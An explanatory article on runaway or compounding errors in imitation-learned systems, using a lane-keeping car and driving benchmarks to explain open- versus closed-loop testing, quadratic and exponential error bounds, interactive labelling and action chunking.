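# Runaway errors in deployed AI systems: how one mistake in an unfamiliar situation leads to more

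## How a system's own actions decide what it sees next

A runaway error is a mistake by an automated system that leads to more mistakes. It can happen in any system that acts in steps, where each action slightly changes the situation the system responds to next. Self-driving cars and robot arms work this way. So do language models, which write text piece by piece, and software agents, which carry out tasks on a computer one command at a time. After a wrong action, the next input may be unlike anything in the system's training data, which makes another mistake more likely. Researchers encountered this problem in self-driving experiments as early as the 1980s.

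Ordinary machine learning assumes that inputs are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they all come from the same source and none depends on another. For example, if a program that labels photographs calls a cat a dog, the mistake does not change which photograph it sees next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a system that acts breaks this assumption, because its outputs affect its later inputs. After a single mistake, those inputs may look nothing like the ones in the training data.

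### A car that has only ever been in the middle of its lane

A car that steers itself along a country road might use a camera that takes ten pictures a second and a neural network that turns each picture into a steering angle. To train the network, engineers record a careful human driver who keeps to the middle of the lane, then adjust the network until its steering angles match the driver's. This is *behavior cloning*, or supervised learning from an expert's recorded actions.

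The *state* is everything about the car's situation at one step that affects what happens next, including its position in the lane, its direction, its speed and the road ahead. The camera image, or observation, shows only part of the state. Santana's textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats the two as the same for simplicity, and the difference hardly matters in this example. The *policy*, here the trained network, is the rule that maps observations to actions. The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in the task. A ten-minute drive at ten pictures a second has T = 6,000. A *rollout* is one run of the policy from start to end, on a road or in a simulator.

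The *training distribution* is the range of states in the recordings and how often each occurs. States that are rare or missing there are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). For this car, every state well away from the centre of the lane is OOD because the human driver never let the car get there.

Now a tree throws a shadow across the right-hand lane line. For a few images the network's output is slightly off, and the car ends up pointing two degrees to the left. At 72 km/h the car covers 20 metres a second, so two degrees carry it sideways by about 70 centimetres every second. Half a second later it is 35 centimetres off-centre and still pointing left, and the left line appears much too close in the camera image. The recordings contain no such image, so they have no steering action to match it. The network still produces a steering angle, as it does for any input. On straight road the recorded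 action was nearly always to steer straight on, but doing that from here takes the car over the line.

The car may also recover if the network has learned enough from bends, where the lane lines shift in the image, to steer back to the right. The car then returns to the middle of the lane, where the images look familiar again.

The process is a *cascade* with four stages: a first mistake, unfamiliar states, worse decisions, and then recovery or failure. *Compounding error* is error that grows this way, because earlier errors make later ones more likely or larger.

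### The stages in real driving systems

First mistakes are common and have ordinary causes. Santana lists several: a network too small to reproduce the expert exactly, too few recordings, noisy sensors, a delay between command and movement, and inconsistent experts. In *OpenLKA*, Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) measured some first mistakes by driving ordinary production cars with lane-keeping assistance around Tampa, Florida. In normal conditions the cars stayed around 15 centimetres from the lane centre. In one case, a car deviated by more than 80 centimetres where white lines were painted on white pavement. In a sudden downpour, a car drifted more than a metre to the right before the system switched itself off. These systems may work quite differently from a cloned network, so the figures show the size of a first mistake but are little evidence of what would have followed without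 the human at the wheel.

The best recent evidence for the later stages comes from Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, who tested leading driving models on turns at junctions in simulators built from real road recordings. They placed one model, garage, at positions from a human's recorded drive and measured where it planned to be two seconds later. Inside junctions, the plan strayed more than a metre from the human's path on 2–3% of frames. When the model drove by itself, this rose to 12%. Some of the rise is probably because a car already off the path tends to plan from where it is, but a rise is what we would expect if errors cascade.

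Gao and colleagues got a cleaner result when they started each turn in one of the simulators from eight slightly different positions. On between a quarter and two fifths of the turns, most models passed from some starting positions and failed from others. The models had corrected the initial differences in heading and speed by ten metres before the junction, so the approach did not determine whether they passed. The runs diverged inside the junction, and five metres in, the failing run had a larger heading error than the passing one in 82% of the pairs.

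To find out which error mattered, the researchers then changed the car's heading or position at the junction entry. Rotating the car by four degrees made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, though the harmful direction differed between models. Moving it sideways by five centimetres made almost no difference (1 failure in 176 runs). The researchers also took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan by the car's current heading error, typically less than two degrees. With this correction, 36 of the turns succeeded, compared with 3 when the same rotation had a random sign, so correcting a small heading error too little was enough to make a turn fail.

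On straight roads, the same models mostly corrected their drift. In one simulator, four of them passed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns of the same length. The effect of an error of a given size therefore depends on how much room the road leaves before the model must steer correctly again.

Not every cloned policy turns one error into many. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues found in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) that plain behavior cloning gave excellent results on the benchmarks then common in research, because a sufficiently flexible network could reproduce the expert almost exactly. Errors start to compound when the network cannot do that, and the problem is worst when the recordings also contain none of the states those errors lead to, as with the car whose driver never drifted.

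An action can also affect the next input without changing the view of the road. Many policies receive their own previous action as part of the input, which helps keep the steering or braking smooth. Spencer and colleagues describe a car approaching a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is almost always still braking, so the network learns to rely more on the previous action than on the light. When it then brakes by mistake, "braking" becomes part of the next input, and it brakes again. De Haan and colleagues had explained this in 2019 as a confusion of cause and correlation. Spencer and colleagues disagree. They argue that the network receives all the relevant variables and would learn the right rule from unlimited recordings that covered every situation. They attribute the problem to limited data or a limited network, together with the feedback from action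 to input.

### Fog, and what the car does in fog

Unfamiliar states can also have causes other than the system's own actions. If there is fog, or the owner takes the car to a city with yellow lane lines, the camera images will differ from the training data however well the car steers. This is *external shift*. In *self-induced shift*, the system's own earlier actions change the states it meets. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine the human expert driving the whole way. The fog would still be there, but the car would not be 35 centimetres off-centre.

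*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes two sources of unfamiliar states, for controllers in general. One is the policy's errors in copying the expert. The other is outside disturbances and errors in the engineers' model of the machine, which shift the states even when the policy copies the expert perfectly. Copying the expert more accurately therefore reduces only the first source.

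In practice, external shift is hard to separate from the shift a system causes through its own actions, because external shift often causes the first mistake. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the effect of altered camera images on a real Volkswagen Passat. A network trained on 150 human drives steered the car at 20 km/h along a city street with parked cars and no lane markings, while software altered the live images. They had already applied the same alterations to a recorded drive and measured how much the steering output changed.

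At higher strengths, artificial sun glare made the network turn the wheel too little in bends, and the car drifted outwards about halfway along the route. This failure was expected, because glare had also had a large effect on steering in the recording. Coarse pixelation had changed the steering on the recording very little, but at full strength it made the car swerve off its path 72% of the way along. Simulated raindrops had caused eight times as much average squared steering error on the recording as pixelation, yet the car finished the route with them at full strength. Each disturbance was external, but its effect on the drive depended on the positions the car then steered itself into, which were not in the recording.

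### Why recorded data hides the problem

The usual way to test a trained network is to hold back some of the data and compare the network's answers with the recorded ones. For the lane-keeping car, that means showing the network pictures from the human's drives and comparing its steering angles with the human's. If the network gets the shadow wrong, the test records a small error and goes on to the next picture, which the human's car took from the middle of the lane. The network's error therefore doesn't affect what it sees next.

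Driving researchers call this an open-loop test because the policy's actions don't affect what it observes next. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives on a road or in a simulator and responds to new observations that its earlier actions helped produce. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover. Adding more recorded data of the same kind does not remove this limitation.

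Gao and colleagues measured the gap between planning from recorded data and driving. NAVSIM, a widely used test, scores a four-second plan made from a single recorded moment. Its newer version also scores plans made from viewpoints near where the human driver was four seconds later. Four released models planned 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns successfully under a strict rule. When the models drove by themselves, their success rates were 9–68%, even under a more lenient rule.

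| Driver | NAVSIM score (newer version) | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The NAVSIM score is based on recorded data and covers all kinds of driving. The other three columns show results from simulators in which the model's own actions move the car. The model with the highest NAVSIM score passed the fewest turns in AlpaSim, and the model with the lowest score passed the most.

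Cascades do not explain all of this. Models did best in the simulator their developers had worked with, which suggests that differences between simulators also matter. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives two more causes. A test on recorded data may mark down a good manoeuvre because the human driver chose another, and a closed-loop result depends on the software that turns a plan into wheel movements. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) gives an idea of how much that software can matter. Its method, which smooths the path between the car's past movement and the planned endpoint without changing the trained model, won a closed-loop driving challenge.

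Recorded data can also be a useful test. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight driving methods on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be the same order), though some methods changed places. Earlier work had found no reliable link between closed-loop results and a simpler measure, the distance between the planned path and the human's. Eight methods is a small sample, and a ranking doesn't measure how often even the best method leaves the road.

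The same caution applies outside driving. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, gives the example of a gripper that grasps an object slightly askew and from then on receives observations that no demonstration contained. A low error on the recorded demonstrations therefore does not guarantee that the robot finishes the task.

### Large single errors and independent errors

A policy can fail badly without a cascade of errors. The lane-keeping car might mistake the edge of an exit ramp for its own lane line and immediately steer into the barrier. The state just before was ordinary, and none of the car's earlier actions led to the mistake, so practice at returning to the lane centre would not have helped.

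Failures caused by gradual drift and by sudden error can look alike from the outcome alone. In the Passat experiments, Lambertenghi and colleagues compared how far the car strayed from its normal path in failed and completed runs, leaving out the last five metres before a failure. When the software blanked out parts of the image, the car strayed about a fifth further in the failed runs. This is consistent with drift that built up, but the failed runs also had the stronger disturbance. With a filter that kept only fine detail, the car strayed no further in the failed run than in the successful one, and it hit an obstacle with little warning after completing 96% of the route.

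People also confuse a run of unrelated mistakes with a cascade. A longer task gives more chances to err, so errors add up even if none of them causes another. For example, if a policy errs independently at one step in a thousand (an invented rate), it makes one error on average in a 1,000-step task and two in a 2,000-step task.

Suppose the error rate rises to one in ten whenever the car is off-centre. If the first mistake comes at step 500 and the car never gets back, the remaining 500 steps produce about 50 more. If the car is back in the middle within five steps, the first mistake leads to half a mistake more on average. Counting errors per rollout cannot separate these cases, and even a cluster of errors may only reflect a difficult stretch of road. Separating them requires a comparison like the one at the junctions, with the same turn and a slightly different state. *Efficient Reductions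 for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that when a cloned policy does not recover, the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon.

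## Why errors can grow with the square of the task's length

A longer task gives a policy more chances to make a first mistake and more steps that can go wrong afterwards. Both quantities grow with the task's length, and multiplying them gives the square.

Suppose the lane-keeping car has only three commands, left, straight and right, so that each command either matches the expert's or doesn't. (With continuous commands, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially, as *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows.) Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different command from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. A test on held-back recordings estimates ε. Each step has a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 when the car is outside its lane and 0 otherwise. Ross and Bagnell proved that the policy's expected total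 penalty over T steps is at most T²ε higher than the expert's.

### Where the two factors of T come from

The proof is short if the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) sketches the idea. We can imagine the policy and the expert starting from the same place on the same road, with the same gusts of wind.

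1. As long as the policy has matched the expert at every step, it is in exactly the state the expert would be in. Its first mistake therefore always happens in a state that the expert visits.
2. Write ε₁, ε₂ and so on for the policy's error rate at each step on the expert's states. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is then at most ε_t.
3. After that mistake, the proof assumes the worst, which is that every step from t to the end costs 1. That is T − t + 1 steps, and never more than T.
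4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T). Since ε is the average of these rates, the sum in brackets is Tε, and the total is T²ε.

The bound has two factors of T because the policy can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and that mistake can affect up to T steps. The proof doesn't depend on what the policy does in unfamiliar states, so T²ε is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

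### The worst case in numbers

Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making its first mistake at each step of a 100-step task, and every step after that mistake is also wrong. The policy is right at step t only if it has made no mistake through step t, which has probability 0.999^t. Its chance of being wrong is therefore 0.1% at step 1, 4.9% at step 50 and 9.5% at step 100. Adding up the chances for all 100 steps gives an average of about 4.9 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

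Hardly any run is close to that average, because about 90% of runs contain no mistakes and the rest contain about 51 wrong steps each.

The limit T²ε allows 10 wrong steps here, about twice as many. A policy can reach it if its mistakes come early. Suppose it errs with probability 0.1 at the first step and never again on the expert's states. The average error rate is still 0.001, but each failed run is now wrong for all 100 steps, so the average is 10 wrong steps per run. An example by Ross and Bagnell has a formula for expected loss of the same form, so no tighter bound holds for every policy with a given ε.

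Ross and colleagues also cite an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006, about a program that predicts a sequence one item at a time. During training, the program receives the correct previous item. In use, it receives its own previous prediction. With a training error rate of ε, the expected number of mistakes can be

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2,

which comes to about 4.7 for the same 100 steps. A simple case that produces this formula is a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1. One slip puts the program out of step, and everything after it is wrong until another slip happens to put it back in step. These lucky second slips are why the answer is slightly below 4.9. They also mean that in a very long sequence only half the items end up wrong.

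The table gives the expected number of wrong steps for ε = 0.001.

| Steps (T) | Isolated mistakes | No recovery | Kääriäinen's example | Limit T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 284 | 1,000 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of mistakes by 10 if each mistake is isolated, and by almost 90 if the system doesn't recover from its mistakes. The growth slows down after that, because a run of T steps can't contain more than T wrong ones.

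For the ten-minute drive with T = 6,000, the limit is 36,000 wrong steps, which is useless because the drive has only 6,000 steps. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) recommends reading T as an effective horizon, roughly how long the effects of one mistake can last. If the car always gets back to normal within 50 steps, the drive has about six departures on average and at most about 300 wrong steps. The quadratic growth then stops at 50 steps, and a longer drive only adds more departures.

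### When a mistake is cheap to repair

How long a mistake's effects last depends partly on the task. The number μ is the most that one wrong action by the policy, in any state, can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A small μ means high recoverability. Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, compare a walker on a wide, flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge. Both may misstep equally often, but a misstep on the field does almost no harm, while one on the ridge can ruin the rest of the walk.

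Ross and colleagues proved that the policy's extra cost is at most μTε (they write u for μ), where ε is now its error rate on the states it reaches by itself. Their proof uses a handover from the policy to the expert. The handover starts at the beginning, so the expert drives the whole way, and moves one step later at a time until the policy drives the whole way. Each move changes who acts at a single step, in a state the policy has reached, with the expert driving from there on. The move changes the cost only if the two would choose different actions, which happens with an average probability of ε, and then it adds at most μ. After T moves the total is at most μTε, which is 0.3 for 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and a μ of 3.

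Here ε means the policy's error rate on the states it reaches itself, not on the expert's states, so the apparent improvement doesn't mean that the same policy makes fewer errors. If the cost is the number of wrong commands, μ is only 1 for the policy that never recovers, because an expert who takes over makes no further wrong commands. The policy still makes 4.9 wrong commands in 100 steps, because its error rate is 4.9% on its own states, compared with 0.1% on the expert's. The formula holds (1 × 100 × 0.049 = 4.9), but nobody could have worked out the 4.9% from the expert's recordings.

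Even on a forgiving road, the policy has to have learned what the expert would do once the car is off-centre. This is why training methods such as DAgger get the expert to label states from the policy's own runs. On the ridge, even that may not help much, because μ can be as large as T, and μTε then becomes T²ε again.

### A challenge to the quadratic penalty

The quadratic bound applies to any policy with a given ε, however the policy was produced, and doesn't specify which policy training will produce. Researchers nevertheless long treated it as a result about behavior cloning itself. Rajaraman and colleagues pointed out that the distinction matters, because on the example Ross and Bagnell had used to show quadratic growth, cloning performs exactly as well as the expert after a single demonstration.

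*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that cloning can avoid this quadratic growth in errors if it uses the logarithmic loss, which is already the usual choice for training language models. The loss for each recorded action is −log p, where p is the probability that the policy gave to that action. It is 0 if the policy was certain of the recorded action, about 0.7 if p was one half, and 4.6 if p was 1%. The sum of these losses over a demonstration equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's actions over the whole run, so training compares policies on entire runs.

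A small example shows why that removes a factor of T. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, all deterministic, and one of them is the expert's. Training discards any candidate that disagrees with a recorded action even once. A candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in one run out of 20 has a probability of 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500, of surviving 200 demonstrations. Even if all the other candidates were this bad, the chance that any of them survived would be below 4%, however long the runs were.

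In general, with n demonstrations and |Π| candidates, the probability that the trained policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run is at most about log|Π|/n. If a departure spoils the entire run, the extra loss is at most about T log|Π|/n, which is linear in T. For a task that only counts success or failure at the end, a spoiled run adds a loss of 1, so the bound doesn't depend on T. In the older analysis, log|Π|/n was roughly the error rate per step. That rate was multiplied by T to get the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run, and by T again for the damage, which made the bound grow with T².

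The result depends on conditions, and the example shows what each one does.

- **The candidates include the expert's policy.** Otherwise every candidate may disagree with the recordings somewhere, and training has to settle for one that does.
- **The policy uses the same parameters at every step.** With a separate network for each step, the number of candidates multiplies at every step, so log|Π| grows in proportion to T and the square returns. This fits with what Rajaraman and colleagues had proved for policies stored as lookup tables, where learning one entry reveals nothing about the others. There the quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner can consult the expert during its own runs.
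- **The expert is deterministic.** If the expert sometimes goes left and sometimes right around the same obstacle, one disagreement proves nothing, and telling two candidates apart takes far more data. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives the two limits side by side: T log|Π|/n for deterministic experts and T√(log|Π|/n) for stochastic ones, meaning experts that choose partly at random. To keep the total extra cost below a fixed amount, the number of demonstrations must therefore grow with T for a deterministic expert but with T² for a stochastic one.

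Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on tasks of different lengths. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the cloned policy did not fall much further behind the expert on longer runs with the same number of demonstrations. The results were less clear for a simple car task and for a task with strings of nested brackets. Walker2d is also not an ideal test, because its actions are continuous and the argument about finite candidates and exact agreement doesn't directly apply to them.

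So the errors of a cloned policy do not have to grow quadratically with the task's length, and a long task is not enough on its own to make cloning fail. But Foster and colleagues did not show that cloned policies recover from mistakes. A policy can meet the linear bound even if every first mistake leaves it lost until the end of the run, because the improvement comes entirely from making that first mistake rarer.

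### Experts that the policy cannot copy

Most of the replies since 2024 concern the condition that the candidate policies include the expert. Bagnell had already called this kind of assumption far too strict in general, and his driving example suggests why. A simple linear policy, cloned from a person playing a racing game, fell off the track three or four times per lap. Its error on held-back data was close to its training error, and no amount of extra data stopped the falls. Training with corrections from the teacher, however, found another linear policy that almost never fell. Presumably no linear policy matched the person exactly, and cloning picked a bad one.

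In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measured how much the policy's runs differ from the expert's with the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the two produce the same runs equally often. In their example, training with the logarithmic loss returns a policy whose distance from the expert is larger than the best candidate's by a factor that grows with the task's length, T. If the best candidate is at a distance of 0.0001, the trained policy can be at a distance of around 0.1 on a 1,000-step task. Multiplying that distance by the number of steps a departure can spoil gives an error that, in the worst case, again grows with the square of T.

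Changing the loss helps only up to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step can multiply errors by a factor proportional to T, including the objectives that interactive methods use. A method that compares whole runs avoids this growth in principle, but it requires far too much computation to be practical. For one simple family of models, they also showed that no efficient algorithm can completely remove the growth, under a standard assumption from cryptography.

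In robotics, a common reason a policy can't copy its expert is that the expert sees more. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained experts for simulated walking and running with full access to the simulator, then trained policies to imitate them from only the last three camera images. A network trained to estimate the simulator's state from images kept making errors, especially early in a run, though imperfect training could explain some of them. Their upper bound on how much worse the policy can do than its expert adds up the remaining uncertainty about the state over all the steps, so the bound grows with the length of the task even if the policy makes the best possible use of its images.

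### Noisy experts and the price of a label

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that when the expert also makes mistakes, cloning may need a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with T. In their setting, noise replaces the expert's action with some probability at every step, and the learner tries to do as well as the expert would without the noise. If 5% of the actions are noise, about 1 run in 170 gets through 100 steps without any, and about 1 in 28,500 gets through 200. If a single bad action takes the run off course, the recordings therefore hardly ever show the later part of a good run.

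If the learner can instead ask the same noisy expert what to do in states from its own runs, the number of runs it needs grows no faster than T². This assumes that the learner knows how the noise behaves, though a related guarantee covers unknown noise when the clean expert is deterministic. Sriraman and colleagues then trained language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and to solve school mathematics problems. Training on the model's own attempts worked clearly better than cloning when the teacher was noisy. The two methods performed about equally well when the teacher was clean, as the result of Foster and colleagues would suggest.

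In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) kept all of Foster and colleagues' conditions but counted single labelled states instead of whole demonstrations. When whole demonstrations are counted, consulting the expert during the policy's own runs brings no general advantage. Li and Zhang's method picks one state from the policy's latest run, asks the expert for the right action there, and updates the policy at once. With N labels, the method does worse than the expert by at most about μT log|Π|/N. Recoverability therefore matters again, because the method needs fewer labels when mistakes are easier to repair.

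Whether this beats cloning depends on the cost of a label, since interrupting an expert usually costs more than recording one. For a task of 1,000 steps, each worth up to one point, with a μ of 10, asking for labels is better by Li and Zhang's formulas as long as a label costs well under 100 times as much as a recorded step. On several of four simulated robot tasks, their method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, although the gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

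## Why errors can grow exponentially in physical control

The bounds in the previous section count how often a policy picks a different command from the expert's. That count means little for a car or a robot arm, whose commands can take any value in a range. If the expert steered 2 degrees and the network outputs 2.003, that counts as an error, and such errors will occur at almost every step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie give an example where the input and output are each a single number. With n examples, a learner can reduce its average error to about 1/n, but it almost never outputs exactly the right answer. The error rate ε is then 1, and the bound T²ε exceeds the number of steps in the task. For continuous commands, we need to know how large the errors are and whether the machine shrinks or amplifies them.

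### Deviations that shrink and deviations that grow

Let x be the lane-keeping car's distance from its intended path, and suppose the policy adds a fixed error e at every step. A simple model of the next step is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + e.

The number a is the share of the deviation that is left after one step, once the car has moved and the policy has made its correction. If the car starts on its path, its deviation after T steps is

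x(T) = e · (a^T − 1) / (a − 1).

This is the sum of *T* errors, each multiplied by *a* for every step since it happened. When *a* = 1, the sum is *T*·*e*. The table uses an error of one centimetre per step.

| a | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 50 cm | 1 m |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 11.6 m | 1.4 km |

With a = 0.9, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the deviation levels off at e/(1 − a), or 10 centimetres. With a = 1.1, every past error keeps growing by 10% per step. The last figure isn't realistic, because the model only holds near the path and a real car would have left the road long before then. But judging by the first column, a short test could easily miss the difference.

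Engineers call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die out. Simchowitz and colleagues use a stricter definition, which compares two runs of the same machine. If the runs differ in starting state or in a command, the effect of that difference after k steps must be at most Cρᵏ times its original size, where ρ is below 1 and the constant C allows for a brief rise at the start. If the commands never differ by more than δ, their combined effect on the state never exceeds Cδ/(1 − ρ). With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 1 cm, this limit is again 10 centimetres.

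A machine is *open-loop stable* if this holds when the commands are fixed in advance, and *closed-loop stable* under a policy if this holds while the policy keeps reacting to the state.

### How slightly wrong feedback changes the outcome

Feedback is the part of a command that depends on the deviation, x. Suppose the car drifts back towards the path by itself, so that 90% of any deviation is left after each step, and the expert doesn't interfere. Two cloned policies each add an error of one centimetre per step. The first otherwise leaves the car alone, as the expert does, so the deviation is multiplied by a = 0.9 at each step before the new error is added. The second has also learned a weak reaction in the wrong direction, which pushes the car a further 0.2x away from the path, so a = 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1.

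Testing on recordings barely distinguishes these policies. If the expert never strayed more than a centimetre from the path, the wrong reaction changes the command by at most two millimetres, on top of the centimetre of error that both policies make anyway. But after 50 steps on the road, the car with the wrong reaction is 11.6 metres off its path, compared with 10 centimetres for the other car.

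When a machine is unstable, a correction in the right direction can still be too weak to stop an error from growing. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*, a talk, uses the machine x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), where u is the command. An expert who commands −1.1x shrinks x to 0.9x at each step, while a clone that commands −0.9x lets it grow to 1.1x. With no feedback, a constant error of one centimetre grows to more than ten metres in ten steps.

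### Two machines that the recordings cannot tell apart

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially even when the machine is open-loop stable, the expert keeps it closed-loop stable, and both respond smoothly and without randomness.

The paper constructs a family of such tasks. From n demonstrations, a learner can copy the expert's commands on the recorded states with a small error that shrinks as n grows. But if the learner returns a simple policy, as the paper defines the term, then on at least one task in the family, the policy does worse than the expert over T steps by at least a constant times that small error times 1.05^T, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 11 for 50 steps, 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200 steps.

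A policy is simple in this sense if it has no memory, its average command changes smoothly with the state, and any randomness in its commands is the same in every state. Ordinary cloned networks are usually close to this. The result holds however the policy was learned, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of actions and rewards. The probability of large errors doesn't shrink as the task gets longer, so the result isn't due to a few rare disasters.

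The proof centers on a pair of machines, each with its own expert. Each machine's state is two numbers, p and q. In the recordings that matter here, p is always zero and q shrinks by a quarter at every step (for one choice of a parameter in the construction). The states and commands are identical for both machines, so the learner can't tell which machine it has, however much of this data it gets.

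The machines differ only when p is not zero. Suppose a policy gives the recorded commands for q and also reacts to p with a command k·p. The next value of p is then

- (1.125 + k)·p on one machine, where p drifts further in the same direction if k is zero, and
- (−0.969 + k)·p on the other, where p flips from one side to the other at every step.

For p to shrink, the number in brackets must lie between −1 and 1. On the drifting machine, this requires k below −0.125, and on the flipping machine it requires k above −0.031, so no value of k works for both. The best compromise, about −0.078, makes p grow by 4.7% per step on both machines, or almost a hundredfold in 100 steps. Copying the wrong expert is much worse, because each expert's reaction brings p to zero in one step on its own machine but more than doubles p at every step on the other.

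A policy that did nothing would be safe on either machine. On the drifting machine, when p grows, it changes q, which then pushes p back. But the recorded commands cancel q's effect on p, so a policy that copies them removes the feedback that kept the machine stable.

The error can grow only after a first mistake moves p away from zero. The full construction adds an opening move to produce that mistake. Some runs start elsewhere, and the expert's first command brings p exactly to zero. That command depends on the starting point in a complicated way, so the clone can only approximate it. This leaves a small nonzero p, which then grows. The argument about k carries over to neural networks because a smooth policy is almost linear close to zero.

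The proof assumes that the learner doesn't know how the machine works. A learner that did know could rule out every policy that destabilises the machine. The result is also worst-case, so it doesn't show how many real tasks have this problem.

Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on a machine built this way. During one training run, error on recordings held back from training fell while performance on 32-step rollouts got worse. Random commands led to larger errors at first but did better than every learned policy by the end of the rollout, because the machine returns to rest unless something keeps pushing it the wrong way.

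### Ways out, and a case with no way out

A policy that gives up any one of the three properties of a simple policy can defeat this construction. Suppose a machine follows x(t+1) = ±2x(t) + u(t), and the sign is unknown. No fixed linear reaction works for both signs. But a policy that alternates between the commands −2x and +2x brings x to zero within two steps, because one of the two commands must be right. If the wrong one comes first, x quadruples in magnitude before it reaches zero. A policy that chooses between the two commands at random also succeeds eventually, although x can become very large if the policy picks the wrong command several times in a row.

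If the machine can be unstable without its controller, even policies with memory and randomness can't avoid exponential error growth on some tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that on these tasks every learner does worse than the expert by at least a constant times 2^T times its small error on the recordings, again up to a ceiling. The result requires a machine with enough state variables, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of T. They remark in their talk that unstable machines are a real concern in aeronautics and much less so for robot arms.

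More varied recordings can help even here. If the expert's states spread out smoothly in every direction instead of lying on a thin line, the performance gap between plain cloning and the expert grows only in proportion to T. This requires the expert to stabilise the machine and the clone's error on the recordings to be small already. For the pair of machines above, recordings with p slightly off zero would show how the expert reacts to p.

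Careful experts seldom stray, so someone has to add this variety to the recordings. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the commands the machine carries out, but record the commands the expert intended. They proved that errors grow at most in proportion to T if half of the recordings contain such noise and the machine and the policies respond smoothly. The noise enters through the commands, as the policy's own errors do, so it pushes the machine furthest in the directions where those errors would grow fastest. It therefore doesn't have to reach every possible state.

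### Committing to several actions at a time

Many robot policies use *action chunking*, which means they predict a series of actions from one observation and carry out several of them before observing again. At 20 actions a second, a chunk of eight lasts 0.4 seconds. Chunking raises success rates a great deal on many tasks, even though the robot can't react to anything that happens during a chunk.

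Zhang and colleagues explain this through stability. Exponential growth requires a loop in which the policy observes a deviation, reacts wrongly, observes a larger deviation and reacts more strongly. Within a chunk, the policy does not react to new observations, which breaks the loop and gives an open-loop stable machine time to settle.

Leaving out the fixed error, when the car with the wrong reaction reacts at every step, its deviation grows by 10% per step and is 6.7 times as large after 20 steps. Suppose the policy instead plans all 20 pushes from one observation and makes each push 10% smaller than the one before, because it predicts that the deviation will fade. After ℓ steps, the deviation is then 0.9^ℓ × (1 + 2ℓ/9) times its original size, which is 1.25 after 5 steps, 1.12 after 10 and 0.66 after 20. The pushes still go the wrong way, but they no longer grow with the deviation they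 cause. With chunks of 13 or more actions, the deviation shrinks from one chunk to the next.

Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the machine is open-loop stable and the chunks are long enough, the total squared deviation is at most the squared error on the expert's states times a constant that doesn't depend on T. The policy must plan using a model of the machine, and it must be able to keep that model stable, but the model doesn't have to be accurate. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the machine's stability, so fairly short chunks can be enough.

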